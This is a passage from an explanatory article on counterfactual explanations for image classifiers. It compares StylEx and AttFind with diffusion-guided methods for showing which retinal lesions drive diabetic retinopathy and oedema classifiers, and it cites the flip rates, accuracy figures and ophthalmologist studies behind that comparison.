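| Wild cats | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% | 47.8 points |
| Leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% | 33.0 points |

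The low figures in the first column help to rule out the possibility that the high ones arose only because changing any ten style values confuses a classifier. If that were so, changing the ten values chosen by association would have flipped far more images than it did.

Classifier-specific training adds almost nothing for faces. The improvement is 0.5 percentage points for gender and 0.9 for age, and with 1,000 images, differences of that size could be due to chance. The training probably adds so little because ordinary portraits already vary widely in glasses, beards and hair colour. The discriminator could easily detect a generator that never drew these features, so the generator learns them without help from the classifier.

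With leaves, by contrast, training the generator with the classifier raises the share of images that AttFind flips from 58.2% to 91.2%. The effect was even stronger for retinal photographs. *Explaining in Style* attributes the gain to subtle features confined to a small area, which a generator trained without the classifier is less likely to reproduce. This explanation fits spots and a rotten tip better than it fits base colour, which is neither small nor hard to see. Perhaps the ordinary generator could already change the colour, which would explain why it flipped more than half of the leaves.

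Wild cats have the largest gain of the five, from 18.9% to 66.7%, but the team's discussion of subtle features mentions only leaves and retinas. Wild cat species differ in their markings, among other things. An ordinary generator has to draw spots and stripes to make realistic images, but it may not have a separate control that changes one pattern into another. Training with the classifier may have added one.

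The generator may instead have learned controls that change many features of the species together, since it receives the classifier's output. Such a control would easily flip the classifier's answer but explain little, and the flip rate doesn't distinguish it from a control that changes a single feature. For cats and dogs or leaves, readers can at least check the named attributes and the user tests. The user study did not include wild cats, so the wild cat result is the hardest of the five to interpret.

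The rate for cats and dogs was low even though most people find them much easier to tell apart than two species of wild cat. According to the team, the classes look so different that changing ten attributes is not enough. It took 40 to flip 94% of the images. If a classifier uses dozens of features to identify a cat, many remain after ten are removed.

Changing the mouth, ears and eyes affects that classifier's score, but even changing six further attributes as well flips its decision for only a quarter of the images. For the other three quarters, the decision depends on many smaller differences outside these attributes. An explanation with 40 parts would cover most of them, but few people could keep it in mind.

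The flip rate also depends on the size of the changes. Van de Geijn and colleagues say that AttFind moves each style value by a fixed amount, and a larger amount would presumably flip more images until they became too distorted. So the percentages are useful for comparing versions of the method, but they do not measure how heavily a classifier relies on ten features in general.

### One face and one leaf

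The flip rates cover many images, but *Explaining in Style* also examines two individual ones, a face whose perceived age depends on five separate cues and a leaf that needs a combination of three changes to flip its classification.

For the face, the team used Independent selection, which tests each attribute alone. Each of the five attributes had a considerable effect on the classifier's output by itself, and they differed from the attributes with the largest average effect across all faces. For the face that van de Geijn and colleagues examined in the same way, the full list of cues was:

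1. adding glasses
2. white hair
3. how much of the neck is covered
4. a receding hairline
5. shiny white hair

Glasses and white hair are also among the top four attributes for faces in general, but the top two, skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness, are missing here. Such differences are expected, because an attribute can only have an effect if it can still be changed in that face. For example, turning someone's hair white will hardly matter if it is already white.

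The first cue is the lack of glasses, which helped keep the classifier's estimate of the person's age down. A heatmap could not have marked something missing from the photograph.

The third cue, a covered neck, is outside the face, and the explanation doesn't show why it matters. Older people in the data might dress differently, or a collar might hide skin that the classifier would otherwise use.

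The five attributes are not necessarily separate reasons. White hair and shiny white hair are clearly similar, and changing both may have little more effect than changing one. Unlike AttFind's search over a whole class, Independent selection does nothing to avoid near-duplicates, so the five effects can't simply be added up.

Three changes to the leaf image together flipped the classifier's answer from "sick" to "healthy". Each change alone barely altered the probability, though it changed the logit substantially, so testing the attributes separately would have been misleading.

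It is tempting to conclude that the classifier was looking for a special combination of the three features, but the result doesn't require one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "sick" is 5 higher than the logit for "healthy", and that each change reduces the gap by 2:

| Changes made | Gap between the logits | Probability of "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.7% |
| One | 3 | 4.7% |
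| Two | 1 | 26.9% |
| Three | −1 | 73.1% |

Each change alone raises the probability by only 4 percentage points, but all three together raise it by more than 72. Each change has the same effect on the logits whether or not the others are present, so the apparent interaction comes entirely from the formula that converts logits into probabilities.

Testing whether the features interact requires comparing the combined change in the logits with the sum of the separate changes. The two are equal in the invented example. If the combined change were much larger, the classifier would be responding to the combination itself. The distinction may not matter much to someone who just wants to know what would have made the classifier call this leaf healthy, because all three changes are necessary either way.

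### Testing against a known bias

In its experiments on animals, leaves and faces, the StylEx team did not test the method on a classifier whose cues they already knew. Singla and colleagues had done this by planting a bias in their smile classifier and checking whether the altered faces revealed it.

Instead, they checked whether the attributes made sense by comparing them with signs of plant disease or with the traits in the bird dataset. This is a reasonable first check, and the flip rates are direct evidence that the altered images affect the classifier. But the list of attributes could be incomplete even if every attribute on it makes sense. If the leaf classifier also used the background of the photographs, and the generator had no good way to vary it, AttFind would still have returned spots and rot.

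Planting a bias in the training data would reveal such an omission. One could train a leaf classifier on data in which every sick leaf lies on grey paper and every healthy one on white, confirm that swapping the paper changes its answers, and then check whether AttFind ranks the background near the top. This is an obvious test because Lang and Mosseri present the discovery of unknown biases as a key benefit of StylEx.

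Van de Geijn and colleagues also pointed out that the original paper shows no misclassified images. Mistakes are often the classifications that most need explaining. Because the classifiers were at least 95% accurate, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain few mistakes, so the flip rates mostly describe images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

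## Why are small signs, such as retinal lesions, hard to show?

The only medical classifier in the 2021 StylEx study detects diabetic macular oedema in fundus photographs, which are pictures of the back of the eye taken through the pupil. They show the retina as an orange disc with branching blood vessels, which enter and leave at a bright oval called the optic disc. The darker area near the middle is the macula, which provides sharp central vision, and the small pit at its centre is the fovea.

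Diabetes can damage the small vessels of the retina. Doctors recognise this damage, diabetic retinopathy, and the swelling that may accompany it by several signs:

| Sign | What it is | Appearance in a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysm | A bulge in the wall of a tiny vessel | Round red dot |
| Haemorrhage | Blood that has leaked into the retina | Dark red dot, blot or streak |
| Hard exudate | A fatty deposit from leaking vessels | Yellow fleck with sharp edges |
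| Cotton wool spot | Swollen nerve fibres where the blood supply has failed | Pale, fuzzy patch |
| Macular oedema | Fluid that thickens the macula | Hard to see directly; nearby exudates are a common clue |

### How many pixels a lesion covers

The Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, an American trial whose grading scheme became a standard, generally counted a red spot as a microaneurysm only if it was less than 125 micrometres across, about the width of a large vein at the edge of the optic disc. Cotton wool spots are larger but usually less than 500 micrometres across. Haemorrhages and exudates range from specks to broad patches.

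Researchers often shrink fundus photographs to 224 × 224 pixels before giving them to a classifier. A common type of camera captures a region of retina about 13 millimetres wide, so each pixel spans about 58 micrometres. Even the largest microaneurysm then covers only about four pixels. A 25-micrometre one covers about a seventh of a pixel, so shrinking the photograph blends it into the background. A 500-micrometre cotton wool spot still covers nearly 60 pixels.

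The smallest signs matter most in early disease. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2023) describes a grading scale in which the mildest grade of retinopathy has only microaneurysms. A few faint dots may therefore be the only visible difference between a healthy eye and a mildly diseased one.

### Why a generator can leave lesions out

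StylEx keeps each generated image close to its original partly by penalizing the L1 distance between their pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the generator replaces a 4-pixel microaneurysm with plain background, so that each of those pixels is off by 0.3. The omission adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the distance. If the image's other 50,172 pixels are off by an average of 0.02, they add about 1,003. The missing lesion accounts for roughly 0.1% of the total.

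Reducing the average error in the rest of the image from 0.02 to 0.0199 would lower the total error by about 5, four times as much as drawing the lesion perfectly would. Higher resolution lets the generator draw the lesion more clearly, but training doesn't favor doing so any more strongly, because the lesion and the rest of the image grow by the same factor. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the same microaneurysm covers only about 76 pixels.

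Lesions are also less predictable than the features of a face. A moustache is always under the nose, but exudates can appear almost anywhere on the retina, and an eye may have none or dozens. The StylEx encoder has to summarise the photograph in 512 numbers, which probably record the course of the large vessels better than the positions of scattered exudates, because the vessels affect far more pixels.

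Diseased eyes are also rare in the training data. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used 46,921 training photographs from a screening programme, of which 38,502 showed healthy eyes and only 238 showed severe retinopathy. The team added photographs from two other collections and trained their generator on images of diseased eyes more often to compensate.

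Without such measures, the discriminator does little to make a GAN draw disease, because a retina without lesions looks realistic. The generator's only error is drawing such retinas too often. Suppose that 18% of the real photographs show disease, as in this training set, and that the generator draws only healthy eyes, all perfectly realistic. For every 100 generated images, the discriminator receives 100 real ones, 82 of them healthy. Its best estimate of the probability that a healthy-looking image is real is then 82/182, or 45%, compared with 50% if the generator had copied the full mix. The penalty for never drawing a diseased eye is small, and it shrinks further as the disease gets rarer.

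Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing realistic high-resolution retina image by style-based generative adversarial network and its utilization*, trained StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, on 276,113 photographs from a health-check centre in Seoul. By their figures, well under 1% came with a note of an abnormality. Forty ophthalmologists distinguished the generated images from real ones with an average accuracy of 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. But a retina specialist who examined 1,000 generated images found that all of them looked normal. If the generator had produced abnormal eyes as often as they were noted in the data, there would have been about seven. A generator can therefore pass a test of realism without producing any images of disease.

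The team did get the generator to draw one disease, a thin film of tissue over the macula, by training it further on 2,671 photographs of that disease. This works when someone has already identified the disease and collected examples. It is less helpful for finding out what a classifier relies on, since that may be a feature nobody has thought to collect examples of.

### Adding the classifier to the training

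StylEx's penalty for changing the classifier's answer increases the loss when lesions are omitted. In the earlier example, the penalty for leaving them out was about 2.65, more than the 1.2 that a missing microaneurysm adds to the L1 distance. Software commonly averages the pixel errors instead of adding them up, which reduces the lesion's contribution to about 0.00002 but leaves the classifier penalty unchanged. The penalty helps only with lesions that affect the classifier's answer, which are the ones an explanation needs to show.

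The effect on the macular oedema classifier was dramatic. *Explaining in Style* reports how often changing up to ten attributes flipped its answer:

| Method | Images flipped |
|---|---|
| Ranking by association, ordinary generator | 0% |
| AttFind, ordinary generator | 0% |
| Full StylEx | 100% |

With leaves, AttFind had flipped more than half of the images even when the generator was an ordinary one. With retinas it had nothing to find, because that generator drew only healthy eyes. (The perfect score for the full method raises a separate doubt, which is whether a generator that receives the classifier's answer simply learns to paint in disease on demand.)

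The team identified the leading attributes as exudates and cotton wool spots, and considers them well aligned with known signs of disease. Exudates are the usual clue to macular oedema. Cotton wool spots are a sign of retinopathy more generally, so the classifier may be responding partly to overall damage to the retina. Both signs are also pale and fairly large compared with a microaneurysm. The result is good evidence that classifier-specific training can restore lesions to the generated images, but it doesn't show that StylEx can draw the smallest ones.

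### Translating between diseased and healthy eyes

Another approach is to start from the photograph and draw only the changes, so that no lesion is lost in compression. *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to study macular oedema. The most reliable diagnosis comes from optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan that shows the retinal thickening. Screening programmes generally use cheaper fundus photographs, in which doctors look for exudates as a rough substitute.

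Earlier work had found that a network detected oedema in photographs much better when its training labels came from OCT scans than when they came from doctors looking at the photographs. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.85 with OCT labels and 0.74 with the doctors' labels. AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. The photographs evidently contained a cue that doctors had missed. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the better network relied mainly on the macula, but not which feature it detected there.

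The team trained two translators together: g, which makes a healthy eye look diseased, and f, which does the reverse. Each has a discriminator that compares its output with real photographs of the target group. A further loss requires a round trip to restore the original:

L_cycle = average of ‖f(g(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖g(f(y)) − y‖₁,

where x is a healthy eye and y a diseased one. This design, known as CycleGAN, doesn't require pictures of the same eye before and after the disease. The team also gave the translators a direct path for copying pixels from the original.

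The classifier took no part in this training. The team kept it separate so that the translators could not learn to slip class information into the images directly, and then used it to check the results. They applied the translators up to four times in a row to 200 photographs:

| Number of translations | Classifier's AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.106 |

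An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier usually gives higher disease scores to the eyes that were originally healthy. Swapping the two groups perfectly would give an AUC of 1 − 0.804 = 0.196. One translation brings the AUC most of the way to that value, and further translations exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Exaggerating the changes made them visible. As eyes became "diseased", exudates appeared and the area around the fovea grew lighter, and the reverse happened as eyes became "healthy". A single translation changed the classifier's scores considerably, but the lightening it produced was too faint to see. The lightened area is much larger than a microaneurysm, so low contrast can also make a sign hard to show.

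Narayanaswamy and colleagues then tested whether these two features contain enough information to detect oedema. They measured the average red, green and blue in ten concentric circles around the fovea and trained a small network on those 30 numbers, which reached an AUC of 0.763. Knowing only whether exudates were present gave 0.741, and combining the two gave 0.822, close to the original classifier's 0.847. This is strong evidence that the colour around the fovea is related to oedema. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that the swelling alters how the foveal pit reflects light, but say this still needs checking against paired scans and photographs.

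The method is weaker as an explanation of the classifier. The translators learned how two groups of photographs differ, not which of those differences the classifier uses. If most of the diseased eyes had come from a camera with a yellow tint, the translators would probably have added the tint whether or not it affected the classifier. The fall in AUC shows that the classifier responds to the combined changes, but exudates and brightness change together, so their separate effects are unknown. Lightening only the fovea and measuring the classifier's score would be a simple way to separate them.

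### Following the classifier's gradients

One can also dispense with the generator. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, adjust the pixels of a photograph x₀ directly so as to

maximise log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε,

where p(k | x) is the classifier's probability for the desired class k and ε is a budget for the total change. The distance is

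‖x − x₀‖_p = (Σ |x_i − x₀,i|^p)^(1/p),

with the sum running over all pixel values. At each step, the procedure finds the image within the budget that the classifier's gradient most favours, and moves part of the way towards it.

The exponent p controls how widely the change spreads across the image. In everyday photographs, p = 1 concentrated the change on a few pixels, often in unnatural colours, while p = 2 also altered the background. The team chose 1.5 as a compromise and called the results sparse visual counterfactuals.

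With an ordinary classifier, this procedure produces adversarial examples, because invisible changes are enough to raise the score. The procedure therefore requires an adversarially robust classifier, one trained to keep its answer under small, deliberately chosen changes. Raising such a classifier's score takes visible changes. Raising the score for Granny Smith apples, for example, made a watermark appear in the picture, which exposed a bias in the training photographs.

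Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, applied the method to retinopathy. They argue that doing without a GAN removes the danger that the generator will hide undesirable behaviour by the classifier. That is a real advantage given how readily generators omit lesions, but robustness made the classifier less accurate:

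| Classifier | Accuracy, main test set | Accuracy, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Robust | 78.4% | 66.1% |
| Average of the two | 89.7% | 87.9% |

Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities restored nearly all the accuracy, and the combined classifier still produced pictures with recognisable lesions. But those pictures show what the combined classifier relies on. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier would still learn little about it, because the changes produced for the ordinary classifier were only vaguely related to the diseased areas.

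To measure how well the changes matched real lesions, the team compared the most strongly altered pixels with outlines of lesions in 41 photographs. They divided the area of overlap by the total area that either covered, so a perfect match would score 1. Counterfactuals for the combined classifier scored 0.13, and those for the ordinary one scored 0.07. Two kinds of heatmap for the combined classifier scored 0.14 and 0.15, so the counterfactuals were no better at locating lesions. They did, however, also show what kind of change would alter the classifier's output. The team had excluded mild retinopathy because such images are difficult for both networks and clinicians, so these results don't cover eyes whose only sign is microaneurysms.

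The method often failed to make a diseased eye look healthy. It covered lesions with false blood vessels instead of replacing them with plain retina. One possible reason is that a dark red haemorrhage is already close in colour to a vessel, so extending a vessel across it uses less of the allowed change to the image than repainting it as retina.

Ilanchezian and colleagues later showed specialists sets of three images, two real and one generated, and asked them to pick out the generated one. Ophthalmologists identified the sparse counterfactuals 90.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The 90.4% includes images with added disease, so the false vessels cannot account for all the correct identifications.

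The false vessels are still evidence about the classifier, which treated them as part of a healthy eye. Abnormal new vessels are the defining sign of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and only 591 of the 45,923 photographs in the main dataset showed that stage. The classifier may have had too few examples to learn that extra vessels can be a sign of disease.

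## Can diffusion models draw the lesions a retinal classifier looks for?

Sparse counterfactuals could cover a lesion with false blood vessels because nothing in the procedure required the result to look like a real retina. Ilanchezian and colleagues added that requirement by having a diffusion model redraw the photograph while the classifier guided the changes. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for everyday photographs. On retinas, it drew small and medium-sized lesions so well that ophthalmologists could barely tell the pictures from real photographs, but it failed on the most advanced disease.

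### Steering the removal of noise

The diffusion model learned from retinal photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Unlike the StylEx generator, it never received the classifier's output as an input, so any push towards "diseased" or "healthy" has to come from the classifier during editing. The procedure has six steps:

1. Add noise to the photograph x₀ up to the halfway point of the noise schedule, which is step 500 of 1,000.
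2. Estimate what the noisy image would look like without its noise.
3. Give this estimate to the classifier, and calculate which changes to the image would raise the probability of the target class.
4. Calculate which changes would bring the estimate closer to x₀.
5. Remove a little noise, and shift the result in the directions found in steps 3 and 4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

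Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the study, give the equations. The noisy image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the schedule. With the usual settings for a linear schedule, √ᾱ_t is about 0.28 at the halfway point. The photograph then has 28% of its original contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. The optic disc and the large vessels cover enough pixels to remain detectable, but a microaneurysm of four pixels is lost.

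Step 2 rearranges the same equation. If ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, the estimated clean image is

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.

The classifier needs this estimate because it learned from clean photographs, and its answers on noisy ones would mean little.

In step 5, a diffusion model normally picks the next, slightly cleaner image at random from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. Guidance moves the mean to μ + Σ · ‖μ‖ · Γ, where

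Γ = λ_c · g_class / ‖g_class‖ − λ_d · g_dist / ‖g_dist‖.

Here g_class is the gradient of the log probability of the target class, and g_dist is the gradient of the distance between x̂₀ and x₀. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the weights λ_c and λ_d control how much each one contributes, so the same weights can be used on different images. Augustin and colleagues could not find weights that worked across images for Blended Diffusion, an earlier method that doesn't normalize the gradients this way.

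The distance term limits changes to the image and is also the main way to recover fine detail hidden by the noise. It restores thin vessels, but it also restores existing lesions.

### Why an ordinary classifier is not enough

When an ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. As with adversarial examples, the classifier's gradient points towards faint, meaningless patterns rather than lesions. In one of Augustin and colleagues' examples, barely visible changes to a photograph of a ladybird led an ordinary classifier to give "weevil" a 99% probability.

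A robust classifier has gone through training that makes such patterns less effective. For a training image x_i with label y_i, Ilanchezian and colleagues minimised

−log p(y_i | x_i) + β · max D_KL[p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x_i)],

where the maximum covers every image x within a distance ε of x_i (a different ε from the noise above). The first term rewards correct answers. The second finds the nearby image on which the classifier's probabilities differ most from those for x_i, and penalises the difference. The team set β to 6. The gradients of the resulting classifier produced clearly visible microaneurysms and haemorrhages.

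For fundus photographs, the team set ε to 0.01, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over all the pixels and colours in an image, this allowance would change each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level in an 8-bit picture. Most of the classifier's robustness therefore probably comes from its starting point, a network already robustly trained on everyday photographs.

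Robustness made the classifier less accurate:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased or not | Accuracy | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Diseased or not | Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.4% |
| Five grades of disease | Accuracy | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Five grades of disease | Weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of normal eyes and the share of diseased eyes that the classifier gets right. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the labels beyond chance and penalises an error more the further it is from the correct grade.

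The small drop in plain accuracy is misleading because 27,005 of the 30,166 test photographs are labeled normal. The two-class task counts mild retinopathy as normal and only moderate or worse cases as diseased. A program that always answered "normal" would be right 89.5% of the time, and the robust classifier is only slightly more accurate than that. If both measures come from the full test set, they imply that the ordinary classifier detects about 66% of diseased eyes and the robust one about 55%.

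Lesions were removed about as well with the ordinary classifier as with the robust one, probably because the noise had already hidden the small lesions and the diffusion model can easily fill the gaps with plain retina. Adding a lesion requires more specific guidance.

### Cone projection

The robust classifier gives better pictures and the ordinary one gives better diagnoses. Cone projection, which Augustin and colleagues devised, combines their gradients. Picture the ordinary classifier's gradient as an arrow, with a cone of directions around it that differ from it by no more than an angle α. If the robust classifier's gradient lies inside the cone, the method uses it unchanged. If it lies outside, the method bends it until it touches the cone's surface, which gives the direction

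u = cos(α) · v + sin(α) · r.

Here v is the ordinary gradient and r is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1. Ilanchezian and colleagues set α to 30°, so u is 0.87v + 0.5r. A small step along u raises the ordinary classifier's log probability 87% as fast as an equal step straight along v, while the r component brings in visible features. (Augustin and colleagues say that the projected direction always raises the ordinary classifier's score. By their formula it would lower the score if the two gradients were more than 120° apart, but in images with so many pixels the angle is usually close to 90°.)

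The bending happens nearly all the time. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that 97.73% of the gradient pairs it measured were more than 60° apart.

Whether lesions appear depends on α. When Ilanchezian and colleagues tried angles of 1°, 5° and 15°, no signs of disease appeared in healthy eyes, but larger angles did produce lesions. At 15° the weight on r is only 0.26, about half its value at 30°. The robust classifier therefore contributes much of what the viewer sees, and it is unclear how well the image still explains the ordinary classifier.

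### How much of the eye may change

The weight λ_d (λ for short) controls how closely the new image must follow the original. Ilanchezian and colleagues tested three values on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 73 normal and 100 diseased. The table gives the share of altered images that did not change the classifier's answer.

| λ | Healthy to diseased | Diseased to healthy |
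|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.1% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6% |

Making an eye look diseased is easier than making it look healthy. Adding a few lesions may be enough to make it look diseased, whereas making a diseased eye look healthy requires removing nearly all its lesions, and the distance term penalizes each removal.

Lower values of λ flip more answers but change more of the eye. At 0.7, the added lesions were few and small, and some were blurred. At 0.3, they were sharper and more numerous. At 0.2, large bright lesions appeared and the pattern of blood vessels changed. When the model removed disease instead, values of 0.7 and 0.5 generally cleared mild and moderate disease but left traces of severe disease. A value of 0.2 removed more of these traces but heavily altered the vessels, and it was still not enough for a few eyes with disease across the whole retina.

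Some vessels also became straighter and less spotty in the "healthy" images. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the method may be capturing real effects of diabetes on the vessels. That is possible, but a weak distance term also allows vessels to change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Straightening only the vessels and measuring the classifier's score would be a better test.

The team chose λ = 0.5 and acknowledged that any choice between 0.3 and 0.5 is a judgement by eye. The number of lesions in such a picture therefore does not show how many the classifier requires, because a different λ would have produced a different number. Lowering λ for each photograph only until the classifier's answer changes would come closer to the smallest sufficient change.

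A trace of disease in a "healthy" image is not always a failure, because the two-class classifier counts mild retinopathy as normal. Other results were plainly wrong. One "diseased" image had no visible lesions, and in one "healthy" image a lesion became brighter.

### From mild to proliferative disease

A second classifier, trained to distinguish five grades, gives a better test of whether the method can draw the smallest signs. The results closely follow the number of examples of each grade among the 46,921 EyePACS training photographs:

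| Target grade | Training photographs | What the altered images showed | Probability of target grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 38,502 | No lesions in most cases | 85–100% |
| Mild | 3,244 | Tiny dots resembling microaneurysms or exudates | 85–100% |
| Moderate | 4,695 | More and larger lesions, including a few haemorrhages | 85–100% |
| Severe | 238 | Usually a couple of scattered haemorrhages | Below 25% |
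| Proliferative | 242 | Usually a couple of scattered haemorrhages | Below 25% |

In one example, the team asked for a mild version of an eye with moderate disease. The exudates disappeared and a single microaneurysm appeared, as one would hope. StylEx had shown only larger, paler signs. But this is a selected example, and nobody counted how often the generated dots matched real microaneurysms in size and position.

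The images for severe and proliferative disease are not counterfactuals, because the classifier did not assign them those grades. They show that a few haemorrhages are not enough for a high score, but they do not show what would produce one.

Ilanchezian and colleagues attribute the missing signs of advanced disease mainly to a shortage of examples. But the diffusion model trained on about four times as many advanced cases as the classifiers, because its data included two extra collections with 1,521 photographs of severe or worse disease. Its images still lacked the signs, so the diffusion model may not be the only problem. The classifiers trained on just 480 photographs of disease this severe and may never have learned to use those signs, in which case their gradients could not guide the diffusion model to add them. The team also notes that its settings favoured small changes.

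Some photographs of advanced disease show laser scars from treatment. A classifier could use these scars as a shortcut, since they are associated with the diagnosis but are not a sign of the disease. The altered images never contained laser scars, which could mean that the classifier ignores them or that the method could not draw them.

### Cross-sections of the retina

Ilanchezian and colleagues repeated the experiment with OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They trained a new diffusion model and new classifiers on 71,231 scans. Each scan was either normal or showed one of three conditions: macular oedema, drusen (deposits beneath the retina) or choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal blood vessels growing from the tissue below the retina).

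The changes matched the textbook signs. Scans altered towards oedema gained cavities, those altered towards drusen gained bumps in a layer that is normally smooth, and those altered towards neovascularisation gained fluid under the retina. Ophthalmologists still recognised these images as artificial more often than they did the fundus images. The drusen, for instance, formed waves that were too regular.

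The most informative error occurred when Ilanchezian and colleagues tried to make badly diseased scans look normal. The method filled the cavities with tissue of the right texture but did not restore the thickness of the retina, which doctors consider when they judge whether a scan is normal. Yet the classifier assigned every altered scan in their selection to its target class with high confidence, so it does not need normal thickness to classify a scan as normal. They suspect that it relies on texture as a shortcut because it was trained mostly on advanced cases, where texture alone is enough to determine the class.

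### One combined change instead of a list

Unlike StylEx, which lists attributes, the diffusion method gives one altered picture, in which microaneurysms, haemorrhages, cotton wool spots and exudates may appear together. As with GANalyze, the viewer can't tell which of these changes affected the score. Copying one lesion at a time into the original photograph and running the classifier again would help separate their effects.

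A diffusion model doesn't produce a list of features, but it works on the whole image, so it avoids StylEx's difficulty with scattered lesions and can add an exudate wherever the gradients favour one.

Ilanchezian and colleagues object that StylEx's retinal images begin to show features of the target class before the classifier's decision changes. This objection is weak, because any gradual change has to raise the classifier's score for the target class before that score crosses the decision threshold. They did not run StylEx on their own photographs because they considered the published code and model details insufficient. It is therefore unclear which method would explain the same classifier better.

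Unlike StylEx's generator, a single diffusion model can serve many classifiers, although cone projection requires a robust classifier for the same task. Each picture takes much longer to make than with StylEx, because the computer has to calculate gradients at every step of noise removal. Fundus images took an average of 1.14 minutes each on a data-centre graphics processor, which Ilanchezian and colleagues consider an obstacle to use during a consultation. The delay matters less for checking a classifier in advance, since 1,000 images would take about 19 hours.

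### Later work

The same laboratory has since made some progress on advanced disease, but by leaving the classifier out. Schmidt, Berens and Müller (2026), in *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images*, trained a diffusion model that receives the grade of disease as a number from 0 to 4, along with a summary of the eye's anatomy. At each step the model estimates the noise without either input (ε₀), with the grade (ε_c) and with the anatomy (ε_s), and combines the estimates as

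ε = ε₀ + w_c · (ε_c − ε₀) + w_s · (ε_s − ε₀).

The weights w_c and w_s exaggerate the effect of each input. To add disease to an existing image of an eye, the team set w_c to 7 and w_s to 1.5.

Schmidt and colleagues' images of proliferative disease contained dense, irregular vessels like those that define this stage. The earlier method had not produced such vessels, although some of the new ones were broken or blurred. A separate classifier graded the generated images and agreed with the intended grades with a weighted kappa of 0.87. A baseline that treated the grades as unrelated categories reached 0.79, or 0.82 when it also received the anatomy. But the grading classifier scored only 0.63 on real photographs. The researchers acknowledge that the generator may be exaggerating the typical features of each grade, or that the labels on the real photographs may contain many errors.

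The pictures show what distinguishes the grades in the training data. They cannot show which of those differences a classifier uses, because no classifier guides the changes. They also don't offer much more detail, at 256 × 256 pixels, and Schmidt and colleagues name higher resolution as a natural next step.

*MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to guide edits to skin and chest images of 512 × 512 pixels. The method compresses each image to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which reduces 786,432 values to 16,384. It then applies the noise, gradients and edits to this compressed version. A mask, recalculated at every step, largely confines the changes to the 20% or 30% of cells where the classifier's gradient is strongest. The method was over 40 times faster than DiME, an earlier classifier-guided method that works on the pixels. It changed the classifier's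 answer in 96.6% of images when turning melanomas into harmless moles or the reverse.

It is uncertain whether this would work for retinal lesions. In a fundus photograph of 512 × 512 pixels, the largest microaneurysm would cover about 19 pixels, less than a third of the 64 that each grid cell represents, so the compression might lose it before the editing began. Zeng and colleagues used a general-purpose image compressor and say that future work should explore ones made for medical images. They also tested only removing pacemakers from chest X-rays, not adding them, because drawing such a detailed object realistically was too hard. Their classifier reads the compressed grid instead of the image, so the pictures explain a specially trained classifier, not one that a hospital already runs on ordinary photographs.

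Higher resolution would not solve the problem of altered vessels. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, tested whether edited OCT scans still show the same eye. They compared three methods that follow a written description instead of a classifier. One of them, SDEdit, adds some noise to the scan and then removes it, as Ilanchezian and colleagues' method does, but it has no distance term. Four clinically trained readers each examined 240 pairs of scans and judged whether both came from the same eye. When the team tuned SDEdit only for realism and successful editing, the readers judged that its edits showed a different eye more often than the same one. A method trained on pairs of real scans of the same eye, taken at different times, preserved identity best.

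If an edit changes the eye along with the lesions, researchers can't attribute the classifier's new answer to the lesions alone. Posada and colleagues found that weaker edits preserved identity better, with little loss of realism or editing success. They also warn that pixel distances, which λ controls in the fundus method, are a poor measure of identity, because a small change can make the eye look like someone else's. They trained a network to recognise whether two scans show the same eye. A similar network for fundus photographs could help researchers choose λ by measuring how well edits preserve identity, instead of judging it visually.

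## What has been found in medical images where doctors did not know the cue?

Ophthalmologists know what exudates and haemorrhages look like, so they can tell whether an altered photograph of the retina shows real signs of disease. But some classifiers predict things that doctors never learn to read from a retinal photograph, such as whether someone smokes. Altering the image could then reveal either a sign that doctors have overlooked or a quirk of the data, and there is no list of known signs to check the result against.

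### Eight classifiers

Lang and Cole-Lewis applied StylEx to eight classifiers for three kinds of medical image:

| Image | Source | Prediction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
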